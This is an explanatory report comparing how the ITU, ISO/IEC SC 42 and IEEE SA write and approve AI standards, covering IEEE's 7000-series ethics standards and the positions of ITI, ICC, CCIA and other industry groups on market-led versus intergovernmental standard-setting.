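# IEEE and industry positions on market-led versus intergovernmental AI standards

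## Who writes AI standards, and who gets to vote

Technical standards for artificial intelligence set out shared terms, test methods or management practices for the people who build, buy and check AI systems. Several kinds of organisation write them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies, and governments set its mandate. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are federations of national standards bodies that share an AI committee, SC 42. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that writes standards through its standards arm, IEEE SA.

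Governments, companies and engineers disagree about who should lead the development of AI standards. Some want companies and experts to decide what to standardise and where, which they call a "market-led" or "industry-led" approach. Others want a larger role for an intergovernmental body, whose members are states and whose mandate those states set. For AI standards, that body is usually the ITU. Much of the disagreement is about procedure, and the procedures differ from how they are popularly described.

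### What a standard is, and where its force comes from

ISO and IEC define a standard as a document, agreed by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the same definition. Consensus means general agreement with no sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity, and at ISO and IEC the committee's leadership judges whether it exists.

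Nobody has to follow a voluntary consensus standard unless a law or contract requires it. A hospital that buys diagnostic software can require conformity with a named standard in the contract, and a supplier who ignores the standard is then in breach. A government can do the same for everything it buys, which leaves firms that depend on public contracts little choice but to comply.

Regulators can attach legal benefits to a standard while leaving it formally voluntary. Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider may show compliance in another way, but must then do so without that presumption.

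The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires member countries to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate. The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, the WTO committee in charge of the agreement adopted six principles for developing such standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and a "development dimension", which concerns whether poorer countries can take part in practice. ISO and IEC cite all six at the front of their joint rulebook (ISO/IEC, 2026). A body that can show it meets these principles has a strong argument that regulators everywhere should use its standards.

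### The three venues

**The ITU** has 194 member states and over 1,000 member companies, universities and other organisations, according to eTrade for all's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability*. Companies join its standardisation arm, ITU-T, as "Sector Members". They pay an annual fee, send staff to the expert committees ("study groups"), submit text and supply editors. Each member state chooses how much it pays.

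Work begins with a "Question", the ITU's word for a topic with defined tasks. A state or a company can propose one. Under Resolution 1, which sets ITU-T's working rules, at least four members must normally commit to support the work, for instance by providing editors or hosting meetings. The states and companies present in the study group must then reach consensus, and an advisory group checks that the Question fits the study group's mandate. If a Question has policy or regulatory implications, or its scope is in doubt, it also goes to the member states, and 70% of those that reply must approve it. The 2022 text of Resolution 1 still applies because delegates to the 2024 standards assembly left any revision to the next one, in 2028, according to ITU's *WTSA-24 Actions* (2025).

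**SC 42**'s members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and others, such as China's, are government agencies. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2025) counted 49 participating members, which are obliged to vote, along with 26 observers and more than 800 experts. Over a third of the national bodies came from developing countries.

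A company cannot propose an SC 42 project in its own name. It has to persuade its national body to propose one, or work through an outside organisation with "category A liaison" status, which may propose work and appoint experts but cannot vote. The experts, often company employees, draft standards in working groups and formally act in a personal capacity. They or their employers cover their time and travel. The national body that runs a committee's secretariat must provide the resources for it. For SC 42, that body is ANSI. ISO and IEC also rely on income from members' dues and sales of standards.

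**IEEE SA**'s own engineers start its standards projects. The *Standards Board Operations Manual* requires a standards committee within one of IEEE's technical societies to send the IEEE SA Standards Board a project request within six months of first deciding to begin. Volunteers then write the draft. In October 2025, the board's new-standards committee recommended a modified request for P2976, a planned standard on explainable AI (IEEE SA, 2025). The IEEE 7000 series on the ethics of autonomous systems went through the same process.

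At IEEE SA, votes belong to individuals or, under the "entity method", to organisations. The entity method makes IEEE SA the only one of the three venues where a company can cast its own formal ballot. Bylaw wording put to an IEEE SA committee in December 2025 would require the officers of an entity working group to represent member organisations (IEEE SA minutes, 2026). Volunteers or their employers cover the cost of drafting, while membership dues and document sales help pay for staff.

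### One test method in three procedures

Suppose some engineers have devised a test method for AI transparency that checks whether a developer's documentation properly discloses a system's training data, capabilities and known limits. The example is realistic enough, since NIST listed transparency about system and data characteristics among the topics that urgently need standards and are ready for them.

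The ITU approves standards, which it calls Recommendations, by one of two routes. A test method looks technical, and technical texts normally take the faster route, the "alternative approval process". ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023) sets out the steps, and the edition now in force, from ITU (2024), left the process unchanged. The draft goes out for a four-week last call. If nobody sends more than corrections of typing errors, it becomes a Recommendation without another meeting.

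A text that receives substantive comments is revised, then goes to either a three-week second review or a study group meeting. At the meeting, the chair first seeks agreement that no state or company opposes. If that fails, only the states' objections count, and the text passes unless more than one state present opposes it.

Regulators also demand transparency, however, and any state at the meeting can declare that the text has policy or regulatory implications. That moves the text to the "traditional approval process", in which the ITU's secretariat asks all member states whether the study group may consider it for approval. At least 70% of the states that reply must agree. The study group can then approve the text only if no state delegation at the meeting opposes it, whereas companies can argue against it but cannot block it.

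In SC 42, the engineers' proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote, and at least five of the members in favour must also nominate experts. Every national body, including observers and bodies outside the committee, can vote in the later ballots on the draft. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes from participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments do not count. Under the single rulebook that ISO (2026) announced for 5 October 2026, a project lapses automatically if it has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

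At IEEE SA, interested people or organisations form a group to vote on the draft standard. According to doc.surf's *IEEE Standards Association*, a copy of a wiki article, at least 75% of the ballots must be returned, and at least 75% of the responses must approve the draft. A review committee then checks whether the draft and the process satisfy IEEE SA's rules and recommends whether to approve the standard.

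The table applies these thresholds to invented turnouts. In the ITU example, 60 states reply to the consultation and 40 attend the meeting. In the SC 42 example, 45 participating members and 15 other national bodies cast countable votes on the draft. In the IEEE example, 80 of 100 ballots come back, with no abstentions.

| Procedure | Enough to pass | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
| ITU, alternative process | At most 1 of the 40 states opposed | 2 states |
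| ITU, traditional process | 42 of 60 replies in favour, then no state opposed | 19 unfavourable replies, or 1 state at the meeting |
| SC 42, ballot on the draft | 30 of 45 participating members in favour, and at most 15 of all 60 votes against | 16 national bodies |
| IEEE SA | 60 of 80 returned ballots in favour | 21 voters |

The second SC 42 test can decide whether a draft passes. If the participating members split 33 to 12 in favor, the draft has 73% support among them and easily passes the first test. But if four of the other 15 national bodies vote no, 16 of the 60 votes are negative, just under 27%, and the draft fails, though it would have passed if only three of them had voted no.

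Under the ITU's approval thresholds, one determined government can block a text on the traditional route, which exists for texts with policy content. This weighs against the common fear that a bloc of governments could vote through a politically loaded AI standard over the objections of the rest. To block a text, however, a government has to send a delegation and recognize in time that the text has policy content, even if its title sounds purely technical.

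A different weakness of IEEE SA is that several employees of one firm can each vote when votes belong to individuals. IEEE guards against this by requiring that no single interest category dominate the ballot, a rule restated in *PSRC WG P&P*, the working-group procedures of its power-system relaying committee (PSRC). How well that works depends on how IEEE sorts voters into categories. A ballot balanced among producers, users and academics might still include hardly anyone from outside the rich countries.

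### Who controls the agenda

Companies help draft ITU Recommendations, which are voluntary until a country writes them into its law. In SC 42, national bodies vote, so a company that dislikes a draft must first win over its country's delegation. The choice is therefore not simply between binding government rules at the ITU and voluntary company standards everywhere else, although people often describe it that way.

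The venues differ in who controls the agenda and the mandate. At the ITU, states ultimately control both. Every four years the standards assembly sets what each study group may work on, through Resolution 2 in ITU's *Resolutions and Recommendations* (2024), and a study group may not approve a text outside that mandate. The 2024 assembly also adopted a new resolution on AI standardisation, which ITU lists as Resolution 101.

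The Plenipotentiary Conference, the treaty-making meeting of all the member states, ranks above the assembly. In Bucharest in 2022 it adopted Resolution 214, the ITU's general resolution on AI. The resolution's title refers to AI technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies, which ties AI to the ITU's traditional field. Anthony Rutkowski recounts in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that the text merged a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments, a slightly surprising origin given governments' current positions. Six proposals to revise it, one from the United States, went to the next conference, in Doha in November 2026.

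SC 42 got its scope when its parent committee for information technology, JTC 1, voted to create it and the management boards of ISO and IEC ratified the decision in 2018. Governments can influence such decisions through their national bodies, quite directly where the body is a state agency, but no meeting of governments has to approve the result. At IEEE SA, the Standards Board authorises each project. A ministry that wanted the ITU to take up some aspect of AI governance could propose a resolution and lobby other governments. To get the same subject into IEEE SA, its officials would have to find a willing technical committee and join the volunteers.

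### The two rules that market-led advocates cite

Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies that are buying or regulating to rely on voluntary consensus standards rather than standards written specially for government, unless doing so would break the law or be impractical. Congress had put much the same duty into law in 1995. The circular, last revised in 2016, defines a voluntary consensus body by its openness, balance of interests, due process, right of appeal, and consensus. It also encourages officials to take part in such bodies.

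This policy has outlasted changes of government. In 2024, under President Biden, NIST described the federal government as one participant among many in a system led by the private sector. In March 2026, under President Trump, NIST's presentation *The International AI Standards Landscape* promoted an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach. The same slides quote the administration's AI Action Plan, under which US officials are to use the country's position in diplomatic and standards bodies to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence. A market-led policy therefore leaves room for considerable government activity. Circular A-119 binds only American agencies and does not limit what the ITU may write.

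The second rule is the WTO's Code of Good Practice, Annex 3 of the agreement on technical barriers to trade. Standards bodies that accept it agree to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones, to avoid creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, and to base their standards on existing international ones where they can. They publish a work programme at least every six months and normally allow at least 60 days for comments on a draft. The code applies to national and regional bodies, while international bodies are assessed against the six principles.

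The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington trade association of large technology companies, cites the code in its case for market-led standards. The code supports open procedures and discourages duplicate work. It gives less support for putting private bodies in charge, since government standards bodies can accept it on the same terms, and WTO members must make sure that their central government bodies accept it.

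## IEEE: ethics standards written by volunteers and adopted by choice

IEEE SA began working on AI ethics in April 2016, about two years before SC 42 was created. It started with a discussion programme, the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems, whose volunteers could not issue standards themselves. IEEE described their job as writing guidance, titled *Ethically Aligned Design*, and suggesting subjects for standards.

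### From guidance to standards projects

More than 100 people wrote version 1, which IEEE released for comment in December 2016 under a licence that let anyone reuse it. Its eight sections covered subjects such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons, and contained over eighty issues and candidate recommendations. Readers sent more than 200 pages of comments. Version 2 followed a year later and added five sections. By then the group had grown to over 250 people, with new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil.

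The 2019 text, which IEEE called the first edition after two drafts, has eight general principles. Under these principles, the people who make and run these systems should respect human rights, treat human well-being as a main measure of success, and give people control over their own data ("data agency"). They should produce evidence that a system does its job, make the basis of its decisions discoverable, and be accountable for those decisions. They should also guard against misuse and specify the skills that operators need.

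Principles like these are hard to check. Two developers can both endorse transparency while one publishes a short manual and the other opens its decision logs to investigators. The standards projects were meant to reduce such differences. Members of the initiative could recommend a project, but the project still needed IEEE SA's usual authorisation.

The first was P7000, on addressing ethical concerns during system design. IEEE Computer Society's *IEEE-CS Sponsors IEEE and IEEE-SA's New Project Defining Model Processes* (2016) announced it that September, three months before version 1 of the guidance came out, so volunteers were drafting the principles and the first standard at the same time. By version 2, IEEE had approved eleven projects, P7000 to P7010. IEEE-USA (2019), the institute's American policy arm, sent NIST a list that ran to P7013.

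### IEEE 7000, from a value to a test

IEEE 7000-2021, the finished version of that first project, gives a product team a procedure for identifying which values a system affects and building them into the system. In an invented example, with invented figures, a company is building a tool to rank applications for warehouse supervisor jobs.

The team starts by exploring the context of use, which covers how the tool will work in practice, who will operate it and whom it will affect. Recruiters will read only the applications near the top of the list, so the team has to consider the applicants nobody will interview, as well as the recruiters and the employer who is paying. It also has to look at the training data, which in this case is ten years of the employer's hiring decisions.

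Next, the team identifies values by asking the people concerned questions from three ethical traditions. Utilitarian questions cover the tool's benefits and harms for everyone affected. Virtue ethics questions cover how long-term use might affect people's character, for instance whether recruiters would stop exercising judgement. Duty-based questions cover which moral rules the tool might lead someone to break. Suppose a representative of the applicants points out that parents and carers often have gaps in their employment history. The team files this under fairness, then ranks fairness against the other values, such as privacy and speed. Senior managers, who have to support the ranking, put fairness above speed in this example.

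Nobody can test "fairness" directly, so the team writes that the tool must not lower an applicant's rank because of time spent caring for family. The standard calls this an ethical value requirement. Engineers turn it into a numerical system requirement. They prepare 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one application in each pair includes an 18-month gap for childcare. The number of shortlisted applications with the gap must be at least 95% of the number shortlisted without it.

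On the first run, the tool shortlists 240 applications without a gap and 192 with one, so it fails because it needed 228 with a gap. In the risk-based design stage, the team compares ways to reduce the problem and decides to retrain the model on more applications from carers. The tool now shortlists 240 without a gap and 233 with one, or 97% as many, and passes. Because real applications vary in ways the test pairs do not, the team also has recruiters read a random sample of the low-ranked ones.

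Throughout, the team records the values, their ranking, the requirements and the reasons for each choice in a "value register", which it shares with the people concerned in a form they can understand. An auditor could use it to trace the 95% back to the remark about carers. If the employer later wants a faster version, the team can use the register to see which decisions it would have to reopen.

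The team chose the 95% figure itself, since IEEE 7000 does not set one. A rival that chose 80% would have passed on the first run, and could also have conformed to the standard if it had followed the procedure and recorded its reasons.

### Transparency, bias and safe failure

IEEE 7001-2021 comes closer to a common yardstick. It grades transparency from 0 (none) to 5, separately for groups with different needs, including users, the general public, safety certifiers and accident investigators. For users, the levels run roughly as follows:

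| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Documentation of how the system works, with example scenarios |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | On request, a brief explanation of what the system has just done |
| 4 | On request, an explanation of what it would do in a hypothetical situation |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs |

With the hiring tool at level 3, a recruiter could find out why an application ranked 212th. At level 4, the recruiter could also find out where it would have ranked without the career gap. A buyer can write a level into a contract and check it on delivery, which is much harder to do with a principle. But a high level is not evidence that the ranking is fair.

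IEEE 7003-2024 covers algorithmic bias. Its users identify the people a system may affect, check how well the data represent them, assess the risks, and keep a "bias profile" of their decisions over the system's life. IEEE published the standard in January 2025. The working group took seven years, according to *IEEE P70003 Standard on Algorithmic Bias is published!*, a notice from Horizon, the research institute where the group's chair and secretary had worked. In that notice the chair, Ansgar Koene, says the standard will provide the accountability needed to show that algorithms are free of "negative bias" against protected groups. That seems too strong. IEEE SA's *IEEE portfolio of AIS technology and impact standards and standards projects* describes the standard more modestly, as processes and methodologies to help users address bias.

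IEEE 7009-2024 provides a baseline of methods for designing mechanisms that help autonomous systems fail safely. A delivery robot that loses its cameras might stop, which is safe on a pavement but dangerous on a level crossing. The project originally also aimed to grade how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, with procedures for testing and certification and advice for the makers of systems that scored badly.

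The rest of the series is uneven:

| Number | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 7002 | Data privacy process | Published, 2022 edition |
| 7005 | Employers' handling of staff data | Published, 2021 edition |
| 7007 | Shared concepts for ethically driven robots | Published, 2021 edition |
| 7010 | Assessing effects on human well-being | Published, 2020 edition |
| 7012 | Machine-readable personal privacy terms | Published January 2026 |
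| 7014 | Systems that imitate empathy | Published, 2024 edition |
| P7004, P7008, P7011 | Children's and students' data; nudging; rating news sources | Listed as unfinished |
| P7015 to P7019 | AI literacy; metaverse; human-robot interaction; security of generative models; "Earth law" | Listed as unfinished |
| P7006, P7013 | Personal AI agents; facial analysis | No longer listed |

IEEE SA's portfolio page still lists 7012 as a project, although IEEE SA's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* gives a publication date for it. One or two other entries listed as unfinished may also be out of date.

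### Where IEEE stands on the ITU

IEEE's views on who should write standards are older than its work on AI. In August 2012, the leaders of IEEE SA and four internet organisations signed the OpenStand principles. These organisations included the Internet Engineering Task Force and the World Wide Web Consortium, whose standards underlie the internet and the web. *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards* (Housley, Mills et al., 2013) reproduces the text. The signatories endorse a model in which global markets drive the spread of standards "regardless of their formal status", adoption is voluntary, and "success is determined by the market". They also commit to due process, broad consensus, transparency, balance, openness and respectful cooperation between standards organisations.

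The OpenStand principles do not name the ITU. IEEE SA's announcement, *Five Leading Global Organizations Endorse OpenStand Principles*, was a little more direct, stating that formal status within "traditional bodies of national representation" need not matter. That phrase covers ISO and IEC as well as the ITU.

IEEE came closest to a direct clash with the ITU two months later. Governments were preparing to revise a telecommunications treaty at a conference in Dubai, and some proposals would have made ITU-T Recommendations mandatory. In a statement in the ITU's online archive, IEEE warned that this would hinder innovation and could slow economic growth. It called on the participants to keep the Recommendations voluntary "without exception", but did not object to the ITU writing them. In a presentation at an ITU symposium the same year, IEEE SA's president, Steve Mills, described different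 models of standard-setting as complementary.

IEEE appears to have made no public statement against an ITU role in AI standards, but it clearly prefers its own model. The board's position statement (IEEE, 2020) puts "direct participation" first among its principles, under which anyone, anywhere, may submit a proposal directly to the peers who decide whether to pursue it. As a criticism of other bodies, this principle applies better to SC 42, where a company cannot propose work in its own name, than to the ITU, where it can.

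On a page for government officials, IEEE SA contrasts state-independent bodies like itself with a "nation-centric" approach in which governments, or bodies close to them, "set or mandate standards". This description only partly fits the ITU, whose Recommendations are voluntary. IEEE SA also seeks government involvement in its own work. By April 2026, 107 government bodies from 64 countries had joined its free engagement programme, which gives them seats on the Standards Board as observers who can advise but not vote.

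In its 2019 comments to NIST, IEEE-USA called for the US government to take an "active role" in guiding the standards system, and for federal and state purchasing rules that favour products consistent with NIST or similar industry standards. It looked to formal standards bodies for stability, consortia for keeping up with rapid change, and open source for community involvement.

IEEE's conduct supports the milder reading of its position. In 2022, ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000 through their joint committee for software and systems engineering. This gave a text drafted by IEEE volunteers the standing of an ISO/IEC standard, which helps with regulators who look to those bodies first. In July 2025, IEEE was a partner in the launch of a shared database of AI standards at the ITU's AI for Good summit. The database contains over 700 standards and technical reports, according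 to Digital Watch's record of the session, *High-level AI Standards panel* (2025). IEEE SA's *IEEE Standards Commitment to Advancing AI Governance Includes Impactful Contributions* (2025) reports that more than 100 of IEEE's standards were included. Bilel Jamoussi, the ITU official who chaired the panel, noted that IEEE SA is a member of all three ITU sectors. IEEE SA returned to the summit a year later, and the ITU's deputy secretary-general opened one of IEEE SA's events, according to its *IEEE @ 2026 Geneva Digital Week*.

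The cooperation has limits. IEC, ISO and the ITU issued the 2025 Seoul Statement on AI standards without IEEE, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). IEEE has also clashed with ISO and IEC over patents. In 2015, it changed its policy on licensing patents that a standard requires, and some patent holders then declined to give the assurances it asks for. In March 2023, JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, resolved that IEEE standards with such refusals on file could not become ISO standards. JD Supra's *ISO Halts Processing of IEEE Standards*, which welcomes the decision, says it covered most of the amendments to the Wi-Fi standard. The dispute matters less for the 7000 series, since ethics procedures probably involve few patents, but it shows that IEEE's sharpest recent conflict over venue has been with ISO and IEC.

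### Who uses the standards

IEEE sells a certification scheme, CertifAIEd, alongside the standards. The scheme offers one certificate for people and another for products, according to ADMIN Magazine's *IEEE Offers Two AI Ethics Certifications*. Assessors examine a product for transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. IEEE describes the scheme as compatible with the EU's AI Act, but certification does not give a product the presumption of conformity that comes with meeting a harmonised European standard.

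IEEE SA's 2025 announcement mentions certified manufacturers and training for governments and charities but gives no numbers. It also credits *Ethically Aligned Design* with informing the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. That is IEEE's own account, but other bodies also take the work seriously. A January 2026 document for the ITU's standardisation advisory group refers to IEEE's "substantial portfolio" of standards related to ethics and rights.

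The clearest link to a law lies outside the 7000 series. In May 2025, IEEE SA announced that it had provided expertise as Indonesia adopted Asia's first regulation on age-appropriate design, a subject covered by IEEE 2089. Another IEEE project, P3119, sets out definitions and a process for government bodies that buy AI systems. Evidence that a 7000-series standard changed how a product treated people is much harder to find. Certificates, database entries and citations show that organisations know about the standards. Before-and-after figures like the hiring tool's 192 and 233 would show more.

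### Objections and replies

Slow drafting is the easiest complaint to document. IEEE 7003 took seven years. Customer Commons' *P7012* dates the privacy-terms project's approval to December 2017, just over eight years before the standard was published. P7004, P7008 and P7011 were already on the 2019 list. SC 42 projects now face a much shorter deadline for reaching the approval stage.

At the 2025 panel, IEEE's president, Kathleen Kramer, said that producing something that "stands the test of time" takes deliberate, open collaboration among all the stakeholders, and that a good text from 2017 should still apply today. Her claim about durability is plausible for IEEE 7000, since a procedure for ranking values does not depend on the type of model. It is less convincing for test methods, because IEEE has had to open new projects for large language models, including P3419 on evaluating them and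 P7018 on the security of generative models. Other venues have the same problem. On the same panel, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the typical standards cycle was "not fit for purpose" for AI.

A more serious objection is that most of the series prescribes procedures but not outcomes. In the hiring example, the firm that settled for 80% could advertise its conformity as truthfully as the firm that insisted on 95%. IEEE can answer that no single threshold would suit a hiring tool, a medical device and a toy, and that 7001 and CertifAIEd supply graded or assessable criteria. That answer is adequate for an engineering team that wants to do well, but a regulator or buyer who needs a minimum still has to set it. IEEE 7000 at least produces a record they can check against that minimum.

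IEEE has conceded the most on paywalls. A small firm or a charity may be unwilling to pay to read standards for ethical design. IEEE SA's *IEEE Introduces New Program for Free Access to AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) announced that selected AI ethics and governance standards would be free. The offer does not cover IEEE's whole catalogue, but it resolves most of the complaint for AI ethics.

The volunteers decide what counts as an ethical concern in system design, and voters cannot remove them. IEEE addresses this through its procedures. Besides the balance rule, anyone in the world may take part, and the group must consider every negative vote that comes with comments, even when a draft already has enough support to pass. People in developing countries can comment electronically without travelling. These rules protect against capture by one company, but they do less for people who have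 never heard of the working group or whose employers will not give them time for years of meetings. IEEE-USA acknowledged part of this problem in 2019, when it told NIST that ethicists, community representatives and others new to standards work would need training and mentoring to take part. ITU delegates, by contrast, answer to governments, although in many countries the government is not accountable to voters either.

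## What trade associations and technology firms argue

Trade associations lobby for the companies whose employees do much of the drafting of AI standards. Their apparent opposition to the ITU could reflect several positions. A company might want the ITU to stay out of AI altogether. It might accept ITU standards for AI in telecoms networks, the agency's traditional field, but object to anything wider. Or it might be happy to use every forum, including the ITU, provided that industry leads the technical work.

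A company that wanted the ITU out of AI would ask its government to vote against the ITU's AI resolutions, while a company that wanted to use every forum, including the ITU, would send editors to its study groups.

### ITI's case in 2019

In the summer of 2019, three years before Resolution 214, ITI made two submissions to NIST, which was preparing a plan for federal work on AI standards. In June, ITI (2019), which represented over 65 technology companies, asked the government to keep relying on Circular A-119 and on voluntary standards led by industry.

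ITI cautioned the government against designating any forum for AI standards, because it considered industry "best positioned" to choose both the subjects and the venues. It gave little support for this beyond saying that leadership in technology comes from industry. A fuller argument might be that companies know which parts of AI systems are stable enough to standardise because they build them, that they pay to implement the standards, and that they can take the work to another body if one produces a poor standard.

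That argument is persuasive for something like a file format, which mostly affects the engineers who use it, but weaker for a bias test. The carers in the hiring example have a stake in how the test is designed, and a company might prefer the venue where it is least likely to hear from them.

ITI said government officials should attend standards meetings consistently, partly because the government buys so much technology, and that NIST should contribute its measurement research. In July, ITI's *Response to Draft “Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards”* (2019) also proposed a coordination board, led by the Department of Commerce, to align what federal departments asked for.

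ITI advised NIST to concentrate on established organisations such as JTC 1, and called SC 42 the primary committee for foundational AI standards. It mentioned IEEE's P7000 projects as a forum for discussing AI ethics. It did not name the ITU in either submission.

ITI argued that a technology must develop before anyone standardises it. Suppose a committee in 2019 had fixed a test for customer-service chatbots that chose from scripted replies. The test would have been nearly useless for the language models that came later, and any law that cited it would have judged those models by the wrong criteria. ITI mainly meant technical specifications, and it thought industry already needed standards for basic concepts and management practices.

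ITI directed its complaint about governments at China, whose standards work it described as a "top-down, government model" that prescribes technical capabilities and may limit innovation by competitors. For example, a standard that required every face-recognition gate to use one type of camera would exclude a rival that reached the same accuracy with a cheaper one, while a standard that set a maximum error rate would let the rival compete. But the ITU, SC 42 and IEEE SA could each write either kind of standard.

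ITI said the WTO code's procedures prevent any one company or country from gaining a strategic advantage. This is an overstatement, because the code does not cover international bodies, and its notice and comment rules do not stop a large firm from sending ten experts when a small one sends none.

ITI was also wary of governments that turn voluntary standards into requirements. In July it warned that a procurement officer who names a single standard may shut out a better product, and it said agencies should ask for alignment with a range of standards instead. It added that nobody should treat standardisation as "a venue for achieving national advantage", a view that other American associations later moved away from.

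### ITI since 2024

ITI's October 2025 submission to the White House concerned American law. *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation* (Smith, 2025) reports that ITI complained of more than 1,000 state AI bills that year and asked for one federal standard to override state rules. "Standard" here means a legal requirement, not a technical document agreed by a standards body. Smith's summary does not mention the ITU or any other international venue.

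NIST (2024) also does not list ITI among the commenters on its draft plan for global engagement on AI standards, but two entries on the list are blank, so ITI may have filed a comment. The 2019 submissions therefore remain the clearest evidence of ITI's views on venues. Anyone who cites ITI as an opponent of the ITU is inferring this from ITI's general dislike of top-down models.

### Which bodies count as market-driven

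The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) represents more than 45 million companies in over 170 countries. Its *AI governance and standards* (July 2025) lists the ITU among prominent "international and market-driven standards bodies", along with ISO, IEC, IEEE and two others. ICC may have meant that some of these bodies are international and others market-driven, but either way it treated the ITU as a normal part of the standards system.

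ICC's practical advice leaned towards ISO and IEC. It called ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, the "cornerstone" of market-driven AI standards. It wanted regional standards to be identical to existing international ones wherever possible. It also supported official use of standards more strongly than ITI had, saying that governments should cite widely supported standards in procurement and could accept conformity with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement.

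ICC's main argument is that conflicting rules raise costs. Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool in ten countries, and testing it against each country's own standard costs $50,000 per country. A shared test would cut the bill from $500,000 to $50,000, which could decide whether a small firm exports at all. But the saving would be the same if the shared test were an ITU Recommendation, so the cost argument supports having one standard per subject but gives little reason to prefer one standards body over another.

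ICC acknowledged some weaknesses in the system it favours. It said standards often emerge from the needs of developers and deployers rather than those of regulators. It also complained that standards bodies start new projects when small changes to existing standards would do, and that some participants, which it did not limit to governments, use the drafting process to pursue policy or trade interests.

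The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has been more specific about where standards should come from. In April 2026 it wrote to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum the General Assembly set up for governments, companies and others to discuss AI policy. CCIA (2026) wanted national rules to rest on standards from "market-driven bodies such as ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42". "Market-driven" is a loose description of SC 42, where the voting members are national bodies, some of them government agencies. If the term means that companies supply much of the expertise, it arguably also covers the ITU's study groups.

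CCIA asked that industry join the Dialogue "on equal footing with governments", and opposed binding frameworks and negotiated outcomes. Gabriel Delsol, speaking for CCIA (2026) at a March consultation, had also argued against "consensus text" and prescriptive recommendations. The Dialogue does not write technical standards, so these were not objections to ITU Recommendations. They were part of a broader case against regulation that raises the cost of selling AI across borders. In the same submission, CCIA criticised rules that require companies to store data locally, disclose source code or pay for publicly available training data.

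CCIA was friendly towards the ITU as a host and suggested that the Dialogue connect with the ITU's AI for Good summit. It also credited UN-led platforms with "fostering early dialogue on artificial intelligence" in comments on a separate UN review of digital policy. The US Council for International Business (USCIB, 2026) likewise supported the Dialogue as a space for sharing practical experience.

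### Speed, science and meetings without companies

Several American groups commented on NIST's draft plan in 2024, under the Biden administration. Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, said industry must keep leading standards development because it develops and deploys the systems. It echoed NIST's observation that top-down processes are slow, and asked for standards "at a speed that will further innovation". It also warned standards bodies not to set standards before the science supports them.

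A committee could meet both requests by choosing only subjects that researchers understand well and then writing quickly. In practice, though, a company that dislikes a draft can use these requests to call the work premature at the start and out of date at the end.

TechNet (2024), a network of technology executives, wanted standards to rest on scientific evidence rather than policy preferences. It worried that NIST's attention to social considerations could distract from consistent ways of evaluating AI. It also raised the problem of "government-only fora", where companies cannot take part, and asked American officials to work with companies when raising standards there so that the private sector could support the results.

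Companies can join the ITU's study groups, so "government-only" does not describe them accurately, but it comes closer to describing the Plenipotentiary Conference. TechNet's remedy would make sense there, because a company that wants to influence the ITU's mandate has to persuade a government.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which has nearly 400 member companies, strongly supported NIST's plan. SIIA (2024) suggested grants to help small and medium-sized firms attend international standards meetings, and ICC later made a similar request for funding and tax incentives. Both were responding to a weakness in the market-led model, where the companies that can afford to send people tend to lead. None of these three American groups named the ITU in its 2024 comments.

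### From neutral procedure to American leadership

By 2025, some associations were openly asking Washington to use international bodies to American advantage. Fourteen of them, including CCIA, TechNet, SIIA and the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote to President Trump that March. The National Foreign Trade Council, which also signed the letter, published it (NFTC, 2025). ITI did not sign.

The associations urged the administration to shape the AI agenda "at all major international fora", and listed the UN, the G7, the WTO, the G20 and the OECD. They also wanted it to work with industry in standards bodies to "write coherent standards and defend U.S. interests". They said they feared that others would write rules that hurt American companies, and cited China's economic influence and the EU's AI legislation.

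This is hard to reconcile with ITI's 2019 advice that standards should favour no nation. It also supports taking part in the ITU, because a government that boycotts a UN agency leaves its decisions to others, which the associations warned against. However, they did not mention the ITU by name, and shaping an agenda could include limiting what is on it.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes a different arrangement, in which the United States would lead an international effort on standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Much of the proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, OpenAI's term for AI systems that take on more of the work of developing their successors.

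The work would run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, and through national industry bodies, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*. It would build on a network of government AI safety institutes. OpenAI suggested three subjects for the standards:

- **Measurement:** how much progress a company has made towards self-improving AI, and how much of its research runs without people.
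- **Human oversight:** which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents:** how to classify, track and report them, using common levels of severity.

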